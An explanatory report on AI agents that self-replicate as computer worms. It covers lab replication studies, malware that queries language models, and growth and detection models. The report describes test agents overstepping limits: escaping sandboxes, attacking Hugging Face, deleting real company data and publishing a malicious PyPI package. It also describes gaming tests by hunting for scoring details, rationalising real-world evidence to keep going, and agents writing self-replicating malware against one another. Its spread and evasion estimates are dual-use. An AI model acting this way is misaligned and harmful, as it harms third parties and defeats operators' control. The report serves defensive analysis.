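- The agent installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself.
- Nobody defended the devices or tried to remove the agent.

Some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with this port open, and Kimwolf spread largely through boxes that required no login, so the open port is less artificial than it looks. However, standard Android protects the port in several ways, and Saxton notes that the researchers treat their results as an upper bound. They also write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

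The separate server is a bigger gap, because switching it off would have cut all eight devices off from the model doing the work. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, according to Tom's Hardware. Smaller models were able to ask a larger one for help but did not make useful requests. So no model in the test was both small enough to run on the devices and able to do the job reliably.

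Saxton's informal test suggests how much ability very small models lose. He ran the one-billion-parameter model on the computer that controls his lights, which has 4 GB of memory, and gave it a list of three devices it could operate. It followed his rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist.

Small models can already do some of the work. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Several of those types, including a Google AI chip and an AMD data-centre GPU, are far more powerful than a TV box, so the result is stronger evidence that Qwen3.5-9B can adapt to unfamiliar hardware than that it can work on weak hardware.

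Notes from earlier copies also helped. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 45 percent of setup attempts at first, and in 61 to 84 percent when each generation left notes for the next, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives the 84 percent figure for the fifth generation. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and p is the success rate, the number of copies doubles in

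T ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

The doubling time is 1.9 times T at 45 percent and 1.1 times T at 84 percent. If T is 28 hours, as estimated for Qwen, the notes would cut the doubling time from 52 hours to 32.

Zhou and Freeman expect a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They base this on the past growth of a general score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The score does not measure replication, and matching GLM-5.2 would only mean passing the simplified test. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, head of the AI testing company EquiStamp, said his own estimate would have been the summer of 2027.

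Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more critical and saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the paper, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). That is a fair response to headlines about an imminent takeover, but the paper describes most of its own limits.

### How long 133,000 copies would take

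A fleet the size of Kimwolf, about two million devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma at 15 devices per copy. Growing from one copy to that many takes about 17 doublings (2^17 is 131,072). At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, that is 50 to 106 days.

This estimate assumes that every setup succeeds, that nobody removes a copy, and that new machines are always available. It also leaves out the time needed to break into 15 machines per copy. If Gemma succeeded as often as Qwen did, 45 to 84 percent of the time, the total would be roughly two to six and a half months.

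Tom's Hardware gives a very different impression, with "around 6,300 agent-years" to infect two million devices. This figure is the total working time of all the agents. Two million setups at 28 hours each are 56 million hours, or roughly 6,400 years. But the agents in a growing worm work in parallel. If every infected device ran an agent that infected another device every 28 hours, two million devices would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Half of the total work would happen in the last 28 hours, when a million agents were running.

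The calculation also assumes one agent and one setup per device, although each copy of Gemma would need 15 devices. For 133,000 copies of Gemma, the total is 1,100 to 2,300 agent-years. Agent-years are a reasonable measure of how much computing the worm takes from its victims, but not of how long it takes to spread.

Removal is a more serious problem for such a worm, because a copy that runs on 15 boxes may stop when any one of them drops out. If boxes drop out independently, a copy lasts on average only a fifteenth as long as a single box. The worm can grow only if the average copy lasts long enough to make another, which takes 71 to 150 hours, so the average box would have to stay infected and switched on for 44 to 94 days. Extra boxes holding duplicate parts of the model would make each copy less likely to stop, but the worm would have to capture more boxes per copy.

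### What two million boxes could do

All 133,000 copies together would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. Anthropic estimates that this equals the output of roughly 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Tom's Hardware considers that unimpressive for a botnet that would have to stay in place for months. An attacker who only wanted computing power would do better to rent a few servers.

The researchers reply that a real worm could also use other kinds of hardware, run different models on different devices, and leave many devices without a model. Faster household hardware probably matters most, since the model's reasoning is the bottleneck. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in AI chips. A device ten times faster than the boxes would reduce setup to between 7 and 15 hours.

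Devices without a model are easier to add, because the agent only has to break in and leave a small program. They can attack websites or relay traffic, as Kimwolf's did, but they add no capacity to run the model, so a worm that adds only such devices grows linearly.

The other common objection is heavy traffic. Tom's Hardware argues that sending models of several gigabytes, and then running one model across many machines, would be very easy to detect. That is plausible on a monitored company network. But 13 GB is about six hours of high-definition video, so a home TV box that downloads that much looks normal.

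The amount of data the boxes would send one another depends on how the worm splits the model. The simplest way is to give each box some of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Each box then sends the next one a list of a few thousand numbers for every token. If the list takes up 6 kilobytes, a box sends about 200 MB a day at 0.39 tokens per second, the speed measured with boxes on a single local network. Other ways of splitting a model require much more traffic and would slow down more if the boxes were in different homes, because data takes longer to travel between homes than within one.

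Traffic volume alone may therefore not reveal such a worm. The traffic pattern is more distinctive, because TV boxes in different homes rarely exchange data with one another day and night. An internet provider can notice this more easily than the owners can. The weights file is also the same in every copy, so a scanner can recognise it, though few TV boxes run one. A match would be suspicious, because hardly anyone has a reason to keep a language model on a TV box.

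Zhou and Freeman see a trade-off between stealth and speed that favours defenders. A slower worm can spread its downloads over more time, but on weak hardware it then has to keep control of the machines it has infected for even longer.

### A few strong machines

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, a co-author of the 2017 study of Mirai, told Engadget that splitting a model across devices is "not full propagation" of the kind earlier worms achieved. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small coordination program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

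The Toronto worm worked somewhat like this. Calling a model remotely takes much less data than copying its weights. If an agent sends 300 requests per target, each containing 20,000 tokens of notes and instructions, the requests total 24 MB at about four bytes per token, or about 1/500 the size of the weights.

An H100 is so much more powerful than a TV box that GPUs are the obvious target for a worm. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Zhou and Freeman expect that more advanced worms could target data centres, but their experiments did not demonstrate this. A worm might not need many GPUs, since the 27-billion-parameter model that Palisade Research tested ran on a single A100, another data-centre GPU.

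Depending on a few GPUs also gives defenders fewer machines to find. If a worm has infected 10,000 devices and five GPU machines serve them all, disconnecting those five stops the other copies from reasoning, unless the worm has already captured a replacement. The owners of the GPU machines have a good chance of noticing, because the worm slows their own work and the machines receive a steady stream of requests from printers and cameras. The 10,000 devices stay infected, though, and an attacker who gives them access to another model could use them again.

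### Calling a commercial model

The most capable models are too large for a worm to carry, and their owners don't publish the weights. Jeff Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself for now because it needs too many resources. A worm could still call such a model over the internet. The essay *Personality self-replicators* argues that early replicating agents will mostly do this and spread without copying their models. TechRadar reports that Anthropic also considered this case, with the agent stealing people's logins to commercial AI services.

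Calling an AI company's model remotely needs the least hardware and data. Because the company's GPUs run the model, even a TV box could work at full speed. If the service produced 50 tokens per second, the 100,000 to 210,000 tokens that Gemma apparently needed would take 33 to 70 minutes instead of days.

When an agent calls a remote model, the AI company receives every request in readable form. It can refuse requests, limit how many an account makes, or cancel the account, which stops every copy that depends on that account. If each copy uses a different stolen account, the company has to find all of them, but it can search its records of them all for similar requests. The account's owner may also notice the charges. On a company network, a printer that contacts an AI service stands out much more than a laptop that does, and administrators can block such services for devices that don't need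 them.

The Toronto researchers note on their website, CleverHans, that these controls disappear if the worm runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware. Canal told Engadget that nobody has found a robust way to prevent people from removing an open-weight model's safeguards. If an attacker runs such a model on a rented server, the company that owns the server can still shut it down. The forum essay predicts that agents will move from commercial models to their own as open ones improve, which would make the AI companies' controls less useful over time.

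A worm could also avoid both the download and the outside service if its victim already has a suitable model installed. The security company Dreadnode has built a prototype of malware that uses the model on its victim's computer, according to *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025). Such malware can reason only on machines that already have a model, and the owner can stop it from reasoning by removing the model or restricting which programs may use it.

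## Has malware that consults a language model spread in the real world?

Attackers have used malware that queries a language model while it runs, but by mid-November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a worm that used one to spread outside a laboratory. The programs known from real attacks used the model for narrow tasks, such as writing a few commands, and none is known to have copied itself.

### Malware found in real attacks

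On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned that someone was sending malicious emails to government bodies in the name of a ministry official. *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (CERT-UA, 2025) describes the attached program, LameHug, which sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face. The model turned the instructions into Windows commands, which LameHug ran to gather details of the computer and copy the user's documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28.

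LameHug did not spread by itself. The attackers emailed it from an account they had broken into. CERT-UA gave no number of victims. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) confirms that it is the same program Google tracks as PromptSteal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as the first malware Google had seen querying a model in a live operation.

LameHug ran the model's commands blindly and its instructions were written in advance, so it was not a reasoning agent. The model could not correct a failed command or choose another target. An ordinary script could have done the same job, but a scanner could have looked for the commands inside it.

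Google also saw attackers use QuietVault, which steals GitHub and npm tokens, the kind of credentials that the package worms of 2025 used to spread. If the victim had AI command-line tools installed, QuietVault prompted those tools to search the computer for other secrets, so the attackers didn't need to supply their own model or account.

The program closest to a reasoning agent is PromptSpy, which runs on Android phones. According to CyberInsider, the security company ESET found it in samples uploaded in January and February 2026 to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. PromptSpy sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini model, which replies with the place to tap. It uses these replies to pin itself in the list of recent apps, so that the user can't easily close it. Computer Weekly quotes ESET's Lukáš Štefanko as saying that AI plays only a minor part in the program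 but could let attackers adapt to almost any device or screen layout, and so reach more victims.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that PromptSpy's operators could probably give the model other goals, because the goal is separate from the fixed prompt. Google found no apps containing PromptSpy in its official store. The number of infected phones is not publicly known, and PromptSpy has no publicly known ability to spread between phones.

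### Prototypes and unfinished programs

ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model running locally, to write scripts that searched a computer's files, copied some of them out and encrypted them. ESET (2025) had found the samples on VirusTotal and never saw them in an attack. A week later, it added that researchers had contacted it about an academic prototype that closely resembled the samples. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies PromptLock as that prototype, built by the doctoral student Md Raz and colleagues to show that a model could run a whole attack.

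PromptFlux, which Google identified in June 2025, is the only program in this group known to include a way to spread. It tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders, two routes that Conficker had used 16 years earlier. This copying did not involve a language model. PromptFlux used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and one version did this every hour. In at least one sample, the author had switched off the function that installed the rewritten code, and Google concluded that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

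HonestCue, which Google first saw in September 2025, used Gemini to write code to download and start another piece of malware. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes it to one person or a small group, probably still testing it, partly because a single VirusTotal user submitted the samples.

MalTerminal is older than all of these. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a program that gives an attacker remote control. There is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, and The Hacker News (2025) notes that it may have been a tool for testing defences.

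| Malware | First reported | What the model did | Where the model ran | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug (PromptSteal) | July 2025 | wrote commands to collect documents | Hugging Face's servers | used in attacks |
| QuietVault | November 2025 | searched for passwords and keys | AI tools on the victim's computer | used in attacks |
| PromptSpy | February 2026 | chose where to tap on the screen | Google's servers | number of victims unknown |
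| PromptFlux | November 2025 | rewrote the malware's code | Google's servers | unfinished |
| HonestCue | February 2026 | wrote code to fetch other malware | Google's servers | probably a test |
| MalTerminal | September 2025 | wrote ransomware or remote-control code | OpenAI's servers | no known use |
| PromptLock | August 2025 | wrote scripts to copy and encrypt files | locally | university prototype |

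### How long a key lasts

A program that calls a commercial model uses a key tied to an account, and the provider can cancel either one. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PromptFlux and PromptSpy. LameHug probably used stolen Hugging Face tokens, which their owners or the company could cancel.

The provider can also disable malware unknowingly by retiring a service it depends on. MalTerminal called an OpenAI service that closed in late 2023, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*, so it could no longer work as written by the time anyone reported it. PromptFlux requested the latest stable release of its model, so it could keep working if an old version was withdrawn, but cancelling its key could still stop it.

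Keys stored in a program also help researchers find it. The security company SentinelOne searched a year of VirusTotal files for them and found over 7,000 samples with more than 6,000 different keys, according to its *LABScon25 Replay*. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most were harmless software whose developers had left a key in it. SentinelOne also searched for stored prompts, and combining the two methods led it to MalTerminal.

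If PromptSpy's key is cancelled, its operators can send a new one to phones that are already infected, so cancelling a key interrupts the program only until they obtain another. They can also send the phones a new address for the control server. Defenders would therefore also have to cut the operators off from the phones, as the Conficker Working Group tried to do with Conficker's update domains.

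Stolen accounts are common enough that criminals sell access to them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges on some victims' cloud accounts passed $100,000 in a day. In one case, a botnet made millions of model requests in about 24 hours before the owner's credentials were cancelled. If an agent needed 300 requests per target, one million would be enough to attack about 3,300 machines, so an attacker could do a lot of damage even with a key that lasts only a day. But the botnet's requests may have had nothing to do with breaking into machines, since thieves also resell access.

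PromptLock ran its model locally, so it had no API key that a provider could cancel. But the model takes up about 10 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, which is too much for most household devices.

### Agents on the attacker's own server

The larger change in 2026 was in attacks where the agent stays on a server the attacker controls. As of February, Google had seen criminals advertise autonomous agents but had no evidence that anyone was using them in attacks. In May it described a suspected Chinese group using agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. In November it reported the first case in which attackers had automated both finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement.

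That case became known because the attackers had left a server open to the internet. It held a multi-agent system called exploit_agent, which used both commercial and local models. The system compared popular web applications before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The project was described as a "pilot" in a comment in one file.

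The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using another agent tool, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Google found that such tools currently favour speed over stealth and leave traces that make them easier to detect.

Neither exploit_agent nor ARTEX is known to copy itself to the machines it breaks into. The attacker can hit many targets by starting more agents, but a captured machine does not start attacking others. The number of victims therefore grows in proportion to the computing power the attacker pays for or steals, and the attacks stop if somebody shuts down the server.

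### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. AFP wrote that they were apparently looking for the test's answers, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, and the company rejects the allegations.

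The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, so hundreds of agents worked on one organisation at the same time, whereas the Toronto worm had only about 20 copies after a week. But OpenAI had started the 1,200 agents for the test. They did not multiply by infecting machines, so the attack is weak evidence of how fast a worm would grow. It does show how quickly agents can attack once somebody supplies the computing power, and that they can divide up work without being set up to do so.

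Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. The incidents involved seven runs, each with one Claude instance working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real.

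Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one to get into a security company's database. Few people have a reason to install a new package from an unknown account, so some of the 15 were probably automated systems that download new packages to inspect them.

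This was the closest of the four incidents to a worm, because a program the model had written ran on other people's machines and sent back credentials. But the 15 systems got the package from PyPI, not from one another, and the model did not copy itself to any of them. Shai-Hulud, by contrast, used each victim's publishing rights to infect more packages. The agent reached 15 systems within a day or two because it distributed the package through PyPI and did not have to break into each machine.

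Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation but carried on, whereas WannaCry quit when it received an answer that only a test environment should have given. Anthropic first accepted the model's statements as an explanation, but later concluded that the model had interpreted strong evidence that it was on the real internet in whatever way let it continue. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent worm might similarly misjudge whether it had left the network its operator meant it to stay in.

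### Faster human attackers, or missing reports?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that models have mainly made human attackers faster. Google found in May that criminals, like other people, use models most often for research and troubleshooting. Some malware contains code that a model wrote but doesn't consult a model when it runs. LongStream, for example, which was used against Ukrainian organisations, is padded with harmless code that checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in November that most attackers are still exploiting known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that people using AI to improve their attacks are currently a bigger threat than AI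 systems acting on their own.

The strongest reason to doubt this picture is that some cases were discovered or reported late. MalTerminal went unreported for nearly two years, and possibly longer. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out the relevant set. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. According to its technical report, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Both companies had complete records of their agents' actions, which the victims of a criminal's agent would not have.

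Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, argues in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that outsiders learn only what AI developers choose to release, and he wants mandatory incident reporting. That would help with accidents in laboratories, but criminals would not report their own malware.

Malware that depends on commercial AI services is probably overrepresented among the known cases. Google can see requests to Gemini, and SentinelOne searched for API keys and prompts stored in files. Both methods are more likely to miss malware that runs an open-weight model on stolen hardware.

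A reporting delay is much less likely to hide a large worm. If a worm kept doubling every 39 hours, the Toronto worm's average pace over the week it ran, it would grow from one machine to 100,000 in about 27 days. By then its break-in attempts would probably have reached honeypots, and some owners of infected machines would have noticed. A worm that stayed within a few organisations could remain hidden for much longer, as Stuxnet did for a year.

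## Could a reasoning agent write and release a fast worm?

The Toronto worm was slow because the model had to work out an attack for each machine. An agent could instead reason once to find a flaw that many machines share and write a small program that exploits it, then release the program. The worm would then be an ordinary scripted one, possibly as fast as Code Red or Slammer, and its copies would not need a model. No worm made this way is publicly known, but AI agents have carried out several of the steps separately.

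### Reasoning once

Let D be the time the agent needs to prepare the worm. In the simple model, a worm that starts from one machine then reaches half its pool after

D + ln(N)/K

D counts only once, no matter how large the pool is. When an agent reasons about every victim, the reasoning time lowers K and so makes every doubling take longer.

The hypothetical worm with 100,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes per second needs about 14 hours to infect half of them. A worm that doubled every 39 hours, the Toronto worm's average, would need about 27 days. An agent could therefore spend 26 days preparing the faster worm and still infect half the machines sooner.

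Slow reasoning would limit how often a new worm appears, but not how fast each one spreads. Attackers could run several agents at once, and m agents that each need time D per worm would produce m/D worms per unit of time.

Defenders would get much less warning of a fast worm written by an agent than of a worm that reasons about each machine. The reasoning worm leaves traces on its victims for weeks while it is still small. An agent could prepare a fast worm entirely on the attacker's own server, where only the companies supplying the model or the server would have much chance of noticing. After the release, defenders would have hours or minutes to respond.

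A worm could also combine the two methods. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid that uses conventional code for routine work and a model only when something unexpected happens, so infected devices don't all have to run a model continuously. Zhou and Freeman describe similar mixed swarms. Such a worm would spread quickly among the machines its fixed code can infect and slowly among the rest. If defenders cut off the model, the fixed code could keep spreading, but only among the first group.

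### Can models find suitable flaws?

A worm like Slammer needs an unusual flaw that lets an outsider run a program on a machine without a password or any action by the owner. Many machines with that flaw must also be reachable.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) has the best published count of flaws found by AI agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Agents using Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 found 41.

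Gemma apparently needed 100,000 to 210,000 tokens to set itself up once on a group of TV boxes. If only one flaw in a hundred suited a fast worm (an invented share), finding a suitable one would take about 10 million tokens, while setting up 133,000 copies of Gemma would take at least 13 billion. The comparison is rough, because Mythos Preview is a much more capable model than Gemma and each of its tokens takes more computing. The agents also only had to find the flaws, not write working attacks. An AI agent made the final decisions, so some of the 266 flaws may not be real.

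The AI break-ins of 2026 used both a zero-day, which is a flaw that has no patch yet, and basic techniques. OpenAI's agents exploited the zero-day in July to get onto the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's models broke into companies with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, Fortune (2026) reports. The automated attack system that Google described in November worked from patches, so it attacked flaws that already had a fix. Palisade Research tested agents only on planted flaws of four well-known types.

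Agents can therefore exploit published flaws and sometimes find new ones. How often they find one that would suit a fast worm is not publicly known.

### Self-replicating code in a test

In the same Anthropic study, agents wrote self-replicating malware without being told to. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

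Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic calls this "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

Anthropic's examples are all about control of the shared machine, where at least some of the agents already had administrator rights. It gives no example of code breaking into a new machine and no rate of spread, although its description could suggest a worm. The test is better evidence of what agents are willing to do than of how well they could write a fast worm. Their willingness varied between models. Claude Mythos 5 ended 98 percent of its runs in a truce, sometimes after locking the others out, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

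An agent that wrote self-copying code to protect its work could also release a worm by accident if it misjudged how far the code would spread.

### A released program is still a scripted worm

A fast worm written by an agent, like one written by a person, could infect only a fixed pool of machines. The agent could not recall released copies to fix an error unless it had built in a way to do so.

An agent could test its program beforehand on a few dozen virtual machines, but some faults appear only on the real internet, such as the wrongly set clocks that kept Code Red alive after its stop date. It is hard to judge how reliable an agent's program would be. In another of Anthropic's experiments, teams of agents had 12 hours to build a computer game, and all of them produced bad games. But a game is a large program that many agents have to build together, while Slammer was 404 bytes long.

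The worm's one advantage would be a newly discovered flaw (a zero-day), which no machine would have a patch for on the first day. Code Red, Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry all exploited flaws that already had a patch, so some owners were protected before the outbreaks began.

That advantage would not last, because a fast worm attracts attention at once. Researchers would capture a copy, write a signature for it and identify the flaw it exploits, which the software's maker could then fix. The agent would therefore need a new flaw for each worm.

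### Shorter gaps between versions

Human authors can change an existing worm quickly. A copy of WannaCry with a different domain appeared within three days, and a corrected version of Code Red appeared about a week after the faulty one. Adding new ways to spread takes longer. Conficker's author took more than five weeks to add two.

Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that Mirai's creators also had to do some work for each new type of processor, at least converting the program to run on it. He thinks AI malware is new in automating such work, although he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. "It's going to change the economics between attackers and defenders," he said.

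A simple calculation shows what shorter gaps could do. If a new worm appears every D days, each one infects N machines, and owners clean a machine after τ days on average, then the average number of infected machines is

N τ / D

If each worm infects 50,000 machines and each machine stays infected for ten days, a new worm every six months keeps about 2,800 machines infected on average. A new worm every month keeps about 16,700 infected, although each outbreak is no larger or faster.

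This assumes that every worm finds the same number of vulnerable machines, but that number depends on what changes between versions. Mirai's history suggests that a new exploit matters much more than a small update such as a longer password list. An agent that produced only slight variations of the same worm would gain little, because they would compete for the same machines.

### Defenders have the same models

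Software makers can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers find them. This works only to the extent that both sides find the same flaws, and Anthropic's experiment with the 15 projects gives some evidence on whether they do.

Besides the 45 cooperating agents, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and found 21 flaws, 12 of which the cooperating agents had also found. If the projects' developers had fixed everything the cooperating agents found, an attacker using the independent agents would still have had nine unfixed flaws. If the developers had used the independent agents and the attacker the cooperating ones, the attacker would have had 254.

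Both groups used the same model, but the cooperating agents used four times as many tokens and found about half their flaws in parts of the code that the other group was not told to search. In the code that both searched, the two groups were about equally efficient. A defender who searches earlier and more widely can therefore remove many of the flaws an attacker would find, but probably not all, and one remaining flaw is enough for a worm.

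Anthropic also found that agents using the same model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of a project the same name. This tendency could help defenders who search the way an attacker does, but the small overlap between the two searches suggests that different instructions are enough to lead agents to different flaws.

Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was and attack machines that don't have the patch yet. If owners install it at a constant rate μ, the share of machines still unpatched after time t is e^(−μt). About 12 weeks after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw that Conficker used, 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it, which makes μ about 0.1 per week. The table compares that rate with a much faster one, at which half of the remaining machines get the patch every three days.

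| Patching speed | Unpatched after one day | Unpatched after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| As with Conficker's flaw | 99% | 67% |
| Half the remaining machines every three days | 79% | 0.2% |

Conficker appeared four weeks after the patch. At the slower pace of patching, an agent that wrote the worm in a day would have found about one and a half times as many vulnerable machines as Conficker did. At the faster pace, it would have found about 500 times as many. Automation would therefore help attackers most against systems whose owners patch within days or weeks, because those owners patch before a slow author can release a worm.

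Defenders have begun to use AI on a larger scale. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its own agents to scan open-source software. On 8 October, it announced a programme to bring its models and engineers to the companies that protect and supply power grids and water systems, according to AFP. These announcements do not show results, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 266 flaws the open-source projects had fixed.

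Bailey recommends the conventional defenses of patches, isolation and good passwords, and expects even AI agents to struggle against well-secured devices. But cheap TV boxes often get no updates, so finding a flaw early does little to protect their owners, and an attacker can exploit it for as long as the box stays in use.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in Import AI (2026) that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet to fight hostile ones, like white blood cells. Somebody tried something similar in 2003 with Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its traffic disrupted networks, and it broke into machines without their owners' permission. A defensive agent that spread by itself could cause the same problems and might be as hard to recall as any other worm.

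## Does slower, reasoned spread last longer?

A worm lasts only while its copies make new copies at least as fast as owners remove the old ones. In the epidemic model, this means that the contact rate K, multiplied by the share s of targets still open, has to exceed the removal rate γ. The condition is easier to read in times than in rates. If a copy needs a time T to make another and survives for a time L on average, the worm grows only if

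L > T/s

Slowness therefore doesn't make a worm last. It raises the time each copy has to survive.

### How long a copy has to survive

The table gives the average survival each worm needs. The times for the two AI models are the setup estimates that Tom's Hardware reported from Anthropic's study, so they exclude break-in time. The time for the Toronto worm is the roughly three days each copy took to capture a machine.

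| | Survival needed if every target is open | If half the targets are open |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 12 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Code Red | 33 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-9B on TV boxes | 28 to 51 hours | 2.3 to 4.3 days |
| Toronto worm | 3 days | 6 days |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B on TV boxes | 71 to 150 hours | 6 to 12.5 days |

These figures understate how long slow worms must survive on a machine. The model counts partial copies, but an agent that loses its machine after 27 of the 28 hours needed to make a copy has made none. If every copy takes exactly T to make and removals happen at random, the average survival time has to exceed T/ln 2, or about 1.44T. That raises the required average from 28 hours to about 40, and from 150 hours to about 216.

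Half of the Mirai infections among household customers who got no warning were gone within 66 hours, while Conficker stayed on a computer for roughly 100 to 270 days on average. An agent as slow as those in the table probably could not sustain itself on devices that lost it as quickly as they lost Mirai. It would have plenty of time to spread among computers like those Conficker infected, if they could run it.

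But a few neglected machines can keep a worm spreading even when most are cleaned quickly. If nine in ten infected machines lose the worm after a day and the tenth keeps it for 100 days on average, the overall average is about 11 days. That is long enough to sustain even a worm that needs 150 hours per copy. Nearly all the new copies would come from the neglected tenth, which the median of one day would not reflect.

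### Does going slowly help a worm hide?

The argument for spreading slowly is that a slow worm attracts less attention, so its copies survive longer. Anthropic's researchers may still be right that the trade-off between stealth and speed favours defenders, and a small extension of the model shows why.

Suppose owners remove copies for two reasons. Some removals have nothing to do with what the worm is doing, such as a reinstalled system or a replaced computer, and happen at a rate γ₀. The others happen because somebody notices an attack. If a copy needs x attempts to capture a machine, and each attempt leads to the copy's removal with probability q, then the average number of new copies each copy makes before its removal is

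R = 1/(γ₀ T + q x)

The worm grows only if R is more than one. T, the time taken over each copy, appears only in the first term, where a larger T makes R smaller. Taking longer gives routine removals more time to happen and doesn't reduce the number of suspicious acts per copy, so it doesn't help the worm.

Suppose worms make three attempts per machine, as in Toronto, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of giving the copy away, and background survival is ten days. A worm that needs one day per copy then makes four copies for each one removed. One that needs three days makes 2.2, and one that needs ten days makes 0.9, so it dies out. Even if nobody ever noticed the three-day worm's attempts, it would make only 3.3, still fewer than the one-day worm.

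Spreading slowly helps a worm when defences react to speed, as the connection throttles of the early 2000s did. If monitoring caught half of all attempts at the one-day pace and only 5 percent at the three-day pace, the faster worm would die out and the slower one would grow. Whether slowness helps depends on what defenders have installed, and nobody has measured this for an agent.

The Toronto experiment doesn't show whether slower, reasoned spread lasts longer, because Guan and colleagues had nobody monitoring the network and did not make the worm hide. In Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University said security staff could have seen the worm scanning the network, repeatedly trying to break in, and trying to gain wider privileges. "Even a basic monitoring setup could flag some of that behavior," he said.

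The number of opportunities to notice a worm depends on how many attempts it makes. The Toronto worm made about 66 per run. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of alerting somebody, a run would have about a 51 percent chance of passing unnoticed. At 5 percent per attempt, that would fall to about 3 percent. The 1 and 5 percent figures are invented, but the count of 66 is real and would be the same if the worm had taken a year.

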